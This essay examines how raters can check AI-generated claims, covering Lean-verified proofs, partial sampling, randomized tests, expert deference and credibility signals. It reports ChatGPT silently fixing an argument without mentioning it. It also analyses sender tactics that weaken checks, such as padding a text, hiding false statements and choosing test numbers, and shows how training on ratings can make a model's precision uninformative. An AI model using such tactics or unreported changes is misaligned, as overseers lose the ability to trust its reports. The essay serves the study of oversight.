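In 2026, AI models began to supply certificates for some of the hardest claims in mathematics. They write the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which every step must follow from a few axioms and the rules of logic. A fairly small program called the kernel checks each step. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about packing spheres, once took people about 20 work-years (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines that AI had generated in 11 days.

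The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture shows that a certificate can work even when the paper is badly written. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP). OpenAI released an AI-written proof on 6 October 2026, with a version in Lean. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs in that release. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". The Lean version let others establish that the theorem was true before they knew why. OpenAI later withdrew three papers from the same release because of a sign error, and none had come with Lean code.

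Readers still need something other than the certificate to understand a result. In October, OpenAI also released a proof that an algorithm can multiply two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) in about n^(9/4) steps. Later that month, the computer scientist Amir Shpilka published an account of the proof for human readers, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026).

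Running the check can also take more time or computing power than a rater has. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reported in November on a Lean proof of the hypothesis with 17.4 million lines. A person reading one line a second without a break would need about 200 days, so a computer has to do the checking, and an ordinary one may not be powerful enough. In the blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a mathematician whom Anthropic asked to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem describes trying to check it. The mathematician's own computer ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

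Most people who hear that Lean has accepted a proof will never run the check. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes such results but calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority". He is right by the definition used here, since a file that is a certificate for someone who runs it is only a credibility signal for someone who hears about it. The signal is unusually good, because anyone with a large enough computer can expose a false report.

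The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026 it accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and so did Nanoda, a separately written checker. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, was sceptical about rechecking proofs with independent checkers, and knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the original kernel missed. But de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explained that the invalid proof relied on a different bug in each program, and that Nanoda's had already been fixed. An up-to-date copy would presumably have rejected the proof.

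Lean's developers fixed the kernel within days. By October, Lean came with four more checkers, as de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that its checking rules cannot lead to a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent. Its creator, Breitner (2026), writes in *Riemann con leche* that people used it when they rushed to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

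### Matching the formal statement to the claim

The kernel verifies that a proof supports the theorem as someone has written it in Lean. A person still has to read that formal statement and compare it with the claim in the headline. McConnell and colleagues similarly insisted that users of simpler certificates must understand why the witness proves the answer.

The post on Xena shows how easily a formal statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers solve aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A plausible Lean version covers all "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0, and is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A formal statement that is easier to prove than the headline claim is more dangerous. It might cover fewer cases or assume something that is never true, and its proof could then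 pass the check without proving the headline claim.

Lean code doesn't always match the claim it accompanies. OpenAI's October release included 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them, according to Xena, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, so a reader who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "proved in Lean" would have been misled by their own assumption. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports a much smaller case, an audit of the site's own 26 Lean files. Six checkers accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site went beyond what the files proved.

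The match is much easier to check for the exponent of matrix multiplication. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. The exponent is the lowest power of n that any method can reach or come arbitrarily close to. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that it is exactly 9/4. With the best possible methods, doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8 rather than 8.

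Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, read the formal statement and found it short and readable. In it, programs can add, subtract and multiply, each operation counts as one unit, and the product must be exactly right. The exponent is defined as the lowest growth rate that such programs can approach, and the statement is that this equals 9/4. A tool called Comparator can check that a Lean proof establishes exactly this statement from the standard axioms. The reader can therefore leave the hundreds of thousands of lines of proof to the computer and concentrate on one short file.

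That file supports the headline but not everything in the paper. The paper's main theorem also allows division and gives a minimum of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications and divisions for every matrix size from 2 upwards. As Maier notes, a 1973 result shows that allowing division makes no difference to the exponent in most settings, but the Lean proof doesn't cover the minimum for each size. When Maier wrote, nobody had publicly reported an independent check. On 5 December, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reported that two separate checkers had accepted a fresh build of the proof.

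Other formal statements are too long to check against the headline claim in an afternoon. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of some of the groups. The post treats the existence of the proof as the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, since a careless mistake in a definition would often make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. But a proof gives less protection against a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove.

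A formal proof whose statement exactly matches a paper's headline claim is still little evidence that the paper's written proof is correct. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a wrong argument for a true inequality and asked for the same argument in Lean. The argument was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1 because it equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT corrected the mistake without mentioning it and returned a valid Lean proof, which certified the inequality but not the argument it had been given.

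Bastounis and colleagues found a similar gap in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. At one step, the paper bounds a quantity by using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result uses five and so proves something weaker. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper's step is wrong, but a mathematician who wants to use it elsewhere would have to check the paper's argument, because the Lean proof reaches the final theorem by a different route.

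## Checking only part of the support

A computer running Lean checks every line of a proof, but most raters can check only a small part of the support they receive. The contractor with twelve citations for drug D has time to open one or two. How much the contractor can conclude from them depends on the model's claim and on who chose which citations to open.

### One check for two facts

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, analysed a very small version of this problem. In one of their examples, a job applicant (the sender) has had two previous jobs. A prospective employer (the rater) wants to hire the applicant only if their average performance in those jobs was good enough, but has time to interview just one former employer. The applicant knows how both jobs went and wants the new job either way.

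Suppose performance in each job is a score between 0 and 1, every score is equally likely, and the two scores are unrelated. The application is justified if the scores add up to at least 1, which is true for half of all applicants. A rater who ignores what the applicant says could call the first former employer and accept if that job's score is at least 1/2. This rater would be wrong a quarter of the time.

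The rater can do better by letting the applicant name the job to ask about, and accepting if that score reaches some threshold t. Applicants will name the job with the higher score. If t is at least 1/2, the rater can go wrong in two ways:

- The rater rejects a justified application when both scores are below t but add up to at least 1. On a square chart with one score on each axis, these cases form a right-angled triangle with two sides of length 2t − 1, so its area is (2t − 1)²/2.
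- The rater accepts an unjustified application when one score reaches t but the other is so low that the sum is below 1. These cases form two triangles, one for each job, with sides of length 1 − t. Their combined area is (1 − t)².

Since every point on the chart is equally likely, the areas are probabilities:

error rate = (2t − 1)²/2 + (1 − t)²

The slope of this curve is 6t − 4, so the error rate is lowest at t = 2/3. Each of the three triangles then has an area of 1/18, and the error rate is 1/6, as Glazer and Rubinstein also find. With a threshold of 1/2, the rater would never turn away a deserving applicant but would accept half of the undeserving ones, so the error rate would be 1/4.

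No rule can achieve an error rate below 1/6. Suppose one applicant has scores of 0.6 and 0.6 and deserves the job, while a second with 0.6 and 0.3 and a third with 0.3 and 0.6 do not. Rejecting the first applicant is a mistake. But if the rater accepts the first applicant after checking the first score, the second applicant can make the same claims, and the check will again show 0.6. If the rater checks the second score instead, the third applicant can be accepted in the same way. So the rater makes at least one mistake among the three (or, if the rule involves chance, the three probabilities of a mistake add up to at least 1). Glazer and Rubinstein show that the chart contains enough separate trios of this kind to force an error rate of at least 1/6.

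In a later paper, *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) let the sender decide which score to prove. The best threshold is still 2/3 and the error rate is still 1/6, because the sender proves the higher score, the one the rater would have asked about. The rater allows for the sender's choice by demanding 2/3 rather than 1/2.

The same paper illustrates the need for this allowance with an election among ten voters. Someone who knows how all ten will vote mentions that three support candidate A. In a friendly conversation, this suggests that A is ahead. If the speaker wants to persuade you that A will win, it is weak evidence, because they would have looked for three supporters to mention.

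A rater can also restrict which selections of facts it accepts. In another of their examples, five facts each have an even chance of supporting the sender. The rater should accept if at least three do, but the sender can show only two. If the rater accepts any two supporting facts, the decision is wrong in 10 of the 32 equally likely cases. If the rater numbers the facts beforehand and accepts only two neighbouring supporting facts, such as the second and third, the decision is wrong in 5 cases.

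#### When a random check is better

Sometimes a single fact is no help on its own. Glazer and Rubinstein imagine a lawyer who argues that two witnesses against a client contradict each other, before a judge who has time to investigate only one of them. They represent each testimony as a number, say from 1 to 9, and the lawyer claims that the two numbers differ. Learning that one of them is 4 doesn't help the judge tell whether the other is different.

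The judge's best rule is to have the lawyer state both numbers, check one witness at random, and accept the claim if that witness's number matches what the lawyer said. If the witnesses agree, the lawyer has to misstate one of the numbers and gets caught half the time. If the judge always checked the first witness, the lawyer could lie about the second. With the random check, the judge is wrong in an average of 4.5 of the 81 possible cases, compared with at least 8 under any rule that doesn't use chance.

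Random checks do worse with the job applicants. Suppose the rater asks for both scores, checks one at random and accepts the applicant if that score was reported correctly. Every undeserving applicant can then report one score truthfully, inflate the other and be accepted half the time, so the error rate goes back up to 1/4. This happens because the rater uses the check to test honesty instead of requiring a high score.

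#### The Nottingham experiment

Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, had 540 students at the University of Nottingham play a version of this game for money. The sender saw two cards, each with a value from 1 to 9, and told the rater what they were, truthfully or not. The hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11 in some sessions, or at least 9 in others. Senders earned a point whenever the rater accepted, and raters earned a point for each correct decision. Before deciding, some raters saw no card, some saw a card the sender picked, and some saw a card they picked themselves.

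| Sum needed for a good hand | Correct with no card | Correct when the sender picked | Correct when the rater picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 52% | 77% | 78% |
| 9 | 64% | 83% | 87% |

Seeing a card helped the raters a great deal, but whether the sender or the rater picked it made no significant difference. Raters used the card differently in each case. In the sessions with a threshold of 11, senders who claimed a good hand showed their higher card 96% of the time, and raters mostly accepted if it was high enough. Raters who picked for themselves checked the higher of the two claims only 65% of the time. They were trying to catch lies, and they caught a lie in 30% of their checks on hands that the sender had called good.

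They could have used their choice better. In an earlier version of the paper, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020) calculated how other strategies would have done against the same senders. Checking a random card and accepting if the sender had reported it correctly and claimed a good hand would have been right 79.2% of the time. Checking the higher claim and accepting only if the card was also 7 or more, which is this game's counterpart of the 2/3 rule, would have been right 84.8% of the time.

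The raters in this experiment knew that there were exactly two cards and that the sender could not forge either, so they could correct for the sender's choice. An AI answer often contains many more statements, perhaps 40, and the sender may claim that all of them are true. If only 38 are true, the sender can still offer any five of those for checking, just as a sender with 40 true statements could. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the rater learns nothing about the other 35. To test this kind of claim, the rater has to choose which statements to check.

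### How much a clean sample is worth

Even a rater who picks at random may learn surprisingly little. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, work out how much confidence a text deserves after it passes a partial check. In their model, a text contains n statements. A reliable text has no false statements, and an unreliable one has f of them. The rater checks b statements at random and passes the text if all of these are true. A reliable text always passes. An unreliable text passes with probability

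q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b statements out of n. If the rater's initial belief that the text is reliable is p, then Bayes's theorem gives the belief after a pass, which Bańka and Chudziak call the *predictive value of a pass*:

predictive value = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Suppose a rater checks five of a text's 40 statements, and an unreliable text would contain two false statements. The unreliable text passes only if the rater skips both false statements, which has a probability of 35/40 × 34/39, or about 76%. A rater who started with a 0.50 probability that the text is reliable should therefore raise it only to about 0.57 if the text passes. The likelihood ratio is only 1.31, about as low as in Palod and colleagues' experiment, even though this rater has run five real tests.

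This check is one-sided because a failure is much more informative than a pass. One false statement proves that the text is unreliable, however many true ones surround it.

#### Padding

A sender can weaken the check by adding true statements. The table, calculated from the formula, shows this effect as a text with two false statements gets longer. The third and fourth columns assume five checks, and the last two give the number of checks a rater needs to reach a belief of 0.8 or 0.9. The rater always starts at a belief of 0.50.

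| Statements | False ones | Unreliable text passes | Belief after a pass | Checks needed for 0.8 | Checks needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 22% | 0.82 | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 2 | 55% | 0.64 | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 2 | 76% | 0.57 | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 2 | 88% | 0.53 | 40 | 53 |

Padding a text with true statements helps the sender get it accepted. It might also lead someone who looks only at pass rates to think that quality has improved. In Bańka and Chudziak's simulations, half of the texts were unreliable, but the share of all texts that passed rose from 61% to 94% as the texts grew from 10 statements to 80.

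For a pass to be as informative on a longer text, the rater has to check about the same fraction of it, which is half for a belief of 0.8 and two thirds for 0.9. This soon becomes impractical, since 20 checks would take 48 minutes at the pace of the people in Jain and colleagues' study. Bańka and Chudziak suggest that organisations either check more as texts get longer or limit the length.

How confident a rater needs to be depends on the stakes. If accepting an unreliable text does four times as much harm as accepting a reliable one does good, the rater should accept a text only when the probability that it is reliable is at least 0.8. Five clean checks would then justify accepting the 10-statement text but none of the longer ones.

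The dilution is much milder when the number of errors grows with the length of the text. If a fifth of the statements in every unreliable text are false, five clean checks lead to a belief of 0.82 that a text of 10 statements is reliable, and 0.76 for a text of 80. Checking a small sample works well for detecting a text full of errors, but it can easily miss one or two mistakes in a mostly accurate text, which is the kind a good AI model tends to write.

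A rater can offset some of the padding by ignoring statements that don't matter. Suppose only eight of the 40 statements bear on whether drug D works, and any false ones would be among those eight. If two were false, five random checks within the eight would catch at least one of them 89% of the time, and finding no errors would raise the rater's belief from 0.50 to 0.90. A critic who pointed to the weakest of the eight could save still more time. But the rater has to judge correctly which statements matter, and a sender who can predict that judgment can put the false statements among those the rater will ignore.

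#### What the model leaves out

To test the formula, Bańka and Chudziak assembled texts from statements that other researchers had labelled as supported by evidence or not. For each combination of length and number of errors, they built 1,000 reliable and 1,000 unreliable texts and ran 20 random checks on each. The results matched the formula closely, which was almost certain to happen because the simulation drew its samples at random and treated the labels as perfect verdicts. The test therefore confirms the arithmetic but provides no evidence about real AI answers.

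Real raters make mistakes. Suppose a rater judges both true and false statements correctly 75% of the time, close to the average in Jain and colleagues' study. A reliable text would then pass five checks only 24% of the time, because the rater would usually reject at least one true statement. Passing all five would raise the rater's belief that the text of 40 statements is reliable from 0.50 to just 0.54. The model also treats all false statements as equally serious and assumes that the rater knows how many an unreliable text would contain.

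Real raters rarely pick statements at random, either. A rater who knows the subject may check the suspicious ones first and do better than the formula predicts. If the sender has put the false statements at the end, a rater who reads from the top and stops when time runs out will do worse.

### Random tests and who draws them

A few random checks can be extremely strong evidence if a false claim would fail most of the possible checks. The Miller–Rabin test uses such checks to support the claim that a number is prime, which can't be done by multiplying factors.

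Take the number 91. The rater picks a test number between 1 and 90, raises it to the power 45 (half of 90), divides by 91 and looks at the remainder. If 91 were prime, the remainder would always be 1 or 90. With the test number 2 it is 57, so 91 must be composite, and the rater knows this without having found the factors, 7 and 13. (For some numbers the test has a few more steps.)

The number 91 passes with 18 of the 90 test numbers, because those 18 leave a remainder of 1 or 90. Michael Rabin proved that no odd composite number passes with more than a quarter of its test numbers. If the rater draws five at random, a composite number passes all five with a probability of at most (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. A prime always passes, so the likelihood ratio is at least 1,024, and five passes raise the rater's belief that the number is prime from 0.50 to at least 0.999. This is true even if the sender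 searched for the composite number most likely to pass.

But suppose that the sender supplies the test numbers. A sender who claims that 91 is prime can report that it passed with 9, 10, 12, 16 and 17. The reported passes are real, and a rater who redoes all five calculations will find no mistake. The sender has picked five of the eighteen numbers that fail to show that 91 is composite, and the rater can't tell from the list how they were chosen. If dishonest senders always choose this carefully, the five passes give the rater no evidence that 91 is prime.

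#### Transferable proofs

Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, uses this test to explain why mathematicians accept very long proofs that probably contain mistakes but don't accept a run of Miller–Rabin as a proof, even though a long enough run makes an error far less likely. The philosopher Don Fallis had argued that they have no good reason for this. Easwaran answers that an ordinary proof is *transferable*, meaning that a competent reader can become convinced by considering its steps alone, without trusting the author about anything, including where the steps came from.

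The equation 8051 = 83 × 97 is transferable in this sense because it doesn't matter whether the sender found the factors by skill, luck or theft. A list of test numbers isn't transferable, because its value depends on the author having drawn the numbers without regard to the result, and the reader has only the author's word for that.

The rater has to draw the test numbers after the sender has settled on the claim. If everyone used the same public list of test numbers, taken for instance from the digits of π, the sender couldn't choose test numbers to suit the claim. But as Easwaran points out, the sender could still choose a claim to suit the list. For example, a sender who needs any prime from a large set can search the set for a composite number that passes with the listed numbers. *Prime and Prejudice* (Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues, 2018) showed that this is a practical danger by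 constructing composite numbers that always passed the tests in several encryption libraries whose test numbers were predictable.

Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replies that readers can check a randomized argument themselves. An author can write that a number is prime and that anyone can confirm it by running Miller–Rabin. Readers then draw their own random numbers, run as many rounds as they like and become convinced without trusting the author. Jackson compares this to an ordinary published proof, which leaves out steps that readers fill in, often in different ways.

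Easwaran anticipated something like this. He grants that readers can repeat the test, but says they then produce new evidence, as scientists do when they repeat an experiment, instead of receiving the author's argument. In *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, Fallis accepts that Easwaran found a gap in his case but denies that transferability explains why mathematicians completely reject such proofs.

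A rater doesn't need to settle the dispute over what should count as a proof, because both sides agree that readers have to trust the author's own list but can avoid this by making fresh draws themselves. For a rater with a computer, the suggestion to run Miller–Rabin is checkable support, while the sender's report of having run it is a credibility signal. An AI model's report that it checked five of its own statements at random and found no errors is also a credibility signal. The report may be true, but the rater would learn more by choosing which five to check.

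### Proofs that a few random looks can check

Composite numbers are easy to catch because they fail most of the possible tests. An ordinary proof is more like the padded text, because one wrong line among thousands can invalidate it, and a rater who reads five lines at random will almost certainly miss that line. In the early 1990s, computer scientists discovered that a sender can rewrite any fully formal proof so that any error shows up in many places. The rewritten proof is called a *probabilistically checkable proof*, or PCP.

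The rater reads the claim and uses random choices to pick a small, fixed number of symbols to read in the rewritten proof. The test is complete, meaning that a true claim has a proof that always passes. It is also sound, meaning that if the claim is false, anything the sender writes in place of a proof fails at least half the time. Ten independent rounds reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to at most 1 in 1,024.

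A simplified example shows how a sender can spread an error out. The sender claims to have 40 hidden numbers, each 0 or 1, that satisfy 40 equations. Each equation specifies whether the sum of some of the numbers is odd or even. If the sender's numbers break only one equation, a rater who checks five equations at random will miss it 87.5% of the time.

Suppose the rater instead flips a coin for each equation and adds together the ones that land heads to get one new equation. The new equation is broken exactly when the sum includes the broken one, so the rater has a 50% chance of catching the error with a single check. This is still true if several equations are broken, because once the other coins have landed, the coin for any one broken equation decides whether the new equation holds.

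To check the new equation, the rater might have to read about half of the 40 hidden numbers. The sender can spare the rater this work by writing out a table in advance, with one symbol for every possible group of the 40 numbers to show whether the group's sum is odd or even. The rater then reads only the entry for the group in the new equation.

A dishonest sender could fill the table with convenient entries that don't correspond to any 40 numbers. To guard against this, the rater also picks two groups at random and checks that their entries fit the entry for the two groups combined, leaving out any number that is in both. A table that is far from consistent will often fail. The sender might still doctor a few entries that the rater is likely to need, so the rater works out each needed entry from two others, one of them for a random group, instead of reading it directly.

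This table would have 2⁴⁰ entries, or about 1.1 trillion, which is absurd for a problem a computer can solve directly in an instant. Harder claims, such as that three colours are enough for a graph, need equations that multiply the hidden numbers together, and their tables are larger still. The PCP theorem of 1992, the field's main achievement, avoids such enormous tables. It shows that the length of the rewritten proof need grow no faster than a fixed power of the length of the original, and that the rater can read the same number of symbols however long the proof is.

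So in principle, someone with a very large computer could convert the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis into this form, and someone with a laptop could check it by reading a few random entries. The sender would have to fix the whole table before the rater randomly chose which entries to read, as with the test numbers for a prime.

The method doesn't extend to claims like the one about drug D. It works because a false mathematical claim has no valid proof, so any proof a sender offers must contradict itself or break a rule somewhere, and the format multiplies these errors. But a text can report that migraine days fell from 8 to 5, when the trial found a fall from 8 to 7, without contradicting itself. However the sender rewrites it, the rater still has to open the trial report to check the numbers.

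## When a credibility signal is good evidence

A rater who opens the trial report on drug D can confirm the figures it gives for migraine days, but still has to trust that the investigators ran the trial, collected the patients' diaries and added up the days correctly. Outside mathematics, nearly every check relies on something the checker takes on trust.

### Why people defer to experts

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that nobody can avoid this kind of trust and that it is usually rational. Hardwig did not have the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer but believed it anyway, and held countless other beliefs in the same way, because "intellect is too small and life too short". Hardwig had also struggled with first-year calculus and expected never to be able to assess the case for relativity. Hardwig thought that people who insisted on working everything out for themselves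 would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than people who asked someone better informed.

Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years building the equipment and about 50 more collecting the data, then searched millions of photographs for the 47 events it reported. Many of the authors could not have explained how their colleagues arrived at a particular number. A researcher who cites such a paper has not repeated the experiment, so Hardwig counts most citations as appeals to authority.

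Hardwig is right that an expert's endorsement doesn't strengthen the overall case for a claim, but it does give a layperson evidence for the claim. He denies this on the grounds that the layperson learns only that the expert has evidence. Suppose an expert endorses 90% of the true claims that come up and 10% of the false ones. An endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 9, about as high as that of a good test. By deferring, though, the layperson gives up the chance to discover that this particular endorsement is one of the expert's mistakes.

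Hardwig adds that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who stands to gain from the answer, is lying or is covering for colleagues. These concerns matter less to other experts, who can test the argument directly.

### Choosing between experts

Hardwig thought that when experts disagree, a layperson can ask other experts which of them is better, and otherwise has to suspend judgment or choose without a rational basis. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, was a little more hopeful and described five kinds of evidence that a novice could use to choose between two experts. Of these, only the experts' arguments can let the novice check the disputed claim.

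| What the novice considers | Check or credibility signal? |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | A check if the novice can judge the premises and the reasoning, otherwise a signal |
| How many other experts agree | Signal |
| Credentials and ratings from other experts | Signal |
| The experts' interests and biases | Signal |
| The experts' track records | Checks of earlier claims, but a signal for the present one |

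Suppose two neurologists debate drug D in front of someone who can't follow the medicine. One answers every objection, while the other leaves most unanswered. Goldman thinks the listener can reasonably, though not conclusively, infer that the first knows more. Quick, smooth replies are much weaker evidence, because coaching can produce them.

Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems if they copy one another. If an expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, one endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 4. If a second, equally good expert judges independently and agrees, the combined ratio is 16. If the second expert believes whatever the first one does, the ratio stays at 4. Goldman shows that the ratio also stays at 4 if the second expert follows the first only some of the time, as long as they are equally likely to do so whether the claim is true or false. The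 second endorsement adds evidence only if the second expert might have caught the first one's error. Ten review articles that repeat one trial's figure for drug D therefore add no evidence beyond the trial itself, while a second trial would add a lot. Agreement among several AI models may also add little if they learned the claim from the same text.

Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs to show how much interests can matter. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. If half the drugs in each group deserved an unfavourable conclusion, at least 90% of those drugs did not receive one in the company-sponsored reports. The absence of criticism in such a report therefore has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.11 in favour of the drug, whereas for the non-profit reports the ratio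 could be as high as 4.2. However, the companies may have sponsored research mainly on their better drugs, in which case their reports were less biased than these figures suggest.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, is more pessimistic about novices than he is. It accepts that they can rarely settle an expert dispute by studying the issue, but doubts that they can reliably reach better-justified judgments by assessing the experts.

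### Signals that cost more to send for a false claim

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explained how a credential can be informative even if its holder learned nothing useful while earning it. In its example, weaker workers produce 1 and stronger workers produce 2, but an employer can see only how much education each worker has. A unit of education costs a weaker worker 1 in money and effort, and a stronger worker 0.5.

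Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education, and 1 to everyone else. Meeting the requirement would cost a weaker worker 1.5 and raise their pay by only 1, so weaker workers don't meet it. Stronger workers do, because it costs them only 0.75. The employer finds that the educated workers produce 2, and keeps the rule. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would separate the groups, since everybody would meet a lower one and nobody would meet a higher one.

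The same reasoning applies to a sender's support for a claim. A signal separates true claims from false ones if

cost of the signal for a true claim < gain from acceptance < cost of the signal for a false claim

Citations, precise detail and careful prose probably met this condition fairly often. A neurologist who had read the research on drug D could list twelve relevant papers in an hour. Someone who had made the claim up would have had to spend days in a library finding papers that seemed to fit, or invent them and risk exposure.

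A cheaper signal can still work if its cost differs enough between groups. If education became ten times cheaper for both of Spence's groups, everyone would find 1.5 units worthwhile, but the employer could separate the groups again by asking for 15. If a unit cost both groups the same, no requirement would separate them, because both would find the same amounts worthwhile.

*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models a case in between, in which AI saves all job applicants effort but saves weaker ones more. Stronger applicants may then have to produce so much more to stand out that the extra work outweighs the savings. They do better to rely first on evidence that AI can't easily replace, such as a supervised work trial.

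When an AI model writes the whole answer, it can add references and exact figures to a false claim about as easily as to a true one.

### After writing became cheap

A credibility signal can stop being good evidence when AI makes it easy to produce. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how closely applications for coding jobs matched the job descriptions on Freelancer.com, a website where people apply for short jobs. Before AI writing tools spread, a clearly better match (by one standard deviation) improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value a close match, because it reflected more effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After the tools spread, employers valued a close match much less, and it no longer predicted completion.

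In April 2023, the site gave some workers a tool that wrote a tailored letter in one click. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between tailoring and getting an employer's reply then fell by 52%. It fell even for letters that workers wrote without the tool, presumably because employers couldn't tell them from the tool's letters. The correlation between replies and workers' reputation scores on the site rose by 22%.

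Reputation may be a poor replacement for an informative letter. Galdin and Silbert estimated that everything else employers could see about a worker, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. In their simulation of a market where letters carried no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. However, Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall rate of hiring or job completion in the five months after the tool appeared.

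Complex prose has become a bad sign in some scientific papers. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang et al., 2025) measured complexity by sentence and word length. More complex preprints were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers inferred AI use from the wording of abstracts, and publication is only a rough measure of quality. One possible explanation is that people with weaker results let AI do more of the writing.

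Citations have remained more reliable, at least as evidence that the cited work exists. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a Lancet study that found a fabricated reference in about one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and about one in 277 in early 2026. The rate rose tenfold, but the study still detected no fabricated references in the great majority of papers.

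A signal that takes no effort to send can still be informative if the sender doesn't choose it to win acceptance. A thermometer can show a high reading as easily as a low one, but the reading is informative because it depends on the temperature. Similarly, an AI model might give exact figures mainly when it has learned them and stay vague when it hasn't. Its precision would then be evidence that a figure is right, although the model could still be precise about a false claim.

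Selecting models for approval makes credibility signals weaker evidence. Suppose a model gives exact figures with 80% of its true claims and 40% of its false ones, giving exact figures a likelihood ratio of 2. If raters prefer exact figures and developers train on those ratings, a model that gives them with every claim will score better, and the ratio will fall to 1. A similar problem arises with expert witnesses in court. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that a witness's manner is an especially poor guide where lawyers pay well for a convincing manner.

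### Links that nobody opens

A link can be evidence for a rater who never opens it, if the sender expected that somebody might. Suppose a sender with a false claim can link to a report that doesn't support it. Acceptance is worth 1 to the sender, exposure costs 9, and any rater who opens the link will notice the problem. If raters open a share c of all links, the sender's average return from the bad link is

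(1 − c) × 1 − c × 9 = 1 − 10c

This is negative once raters open more than a tenth of the links. In general, it is negative when the share of links they open exceeds gain / (gain + loss).

Raters won't keep opening links that always turn out to be good, though. If opening a link takes a minute, and accepting a false claim does as much harm as wasting 20 minutes, opening a link is worthwhile only if more than one linked claim in 20 is false. When fewer are false, raters stop opening links and senders start to cheat, but when more are false, raters open more links and senders no longer gain from cheating. The two sides are in balance when raters open 10% of links and 5% of linked claims are false. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

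An unopened link is strong evidence at that balance. Suppose 60% of all claims are true and every true claim comes with a link. If 5% of linked claims are false, then about 8% of false claims have a link, which gives the link a likelihood ratio of about 12.7. A rater who was 60% confident in a claim can be 95% confident after seeing the link, without opening it. The link works as a credibility signal for this rater because raters sometimes use such links to check claims.

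In this model, a heavier penalty lets raters open fewer links but leaves the share of linked claims that are false at 5%, because that share depends on how long a check takes and how much harm a mistake does. Halving the time a check takes would halve the share to 2.5%. A sender who gives the exact page therefore makes the link better evidence even for raters who never open it, provided they know how easy the check would be.

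The argument fails if the sender loses nothing when a bad link is found, since raters would then have to open every link to deter bad ones. This may be true of an AI model in a single chat, because a user who finds a bad link might just close the window, and the model will answer the next user in the same way. A penalty could still come through the company behind the model, which could train the model against bad links or lose customers over them.

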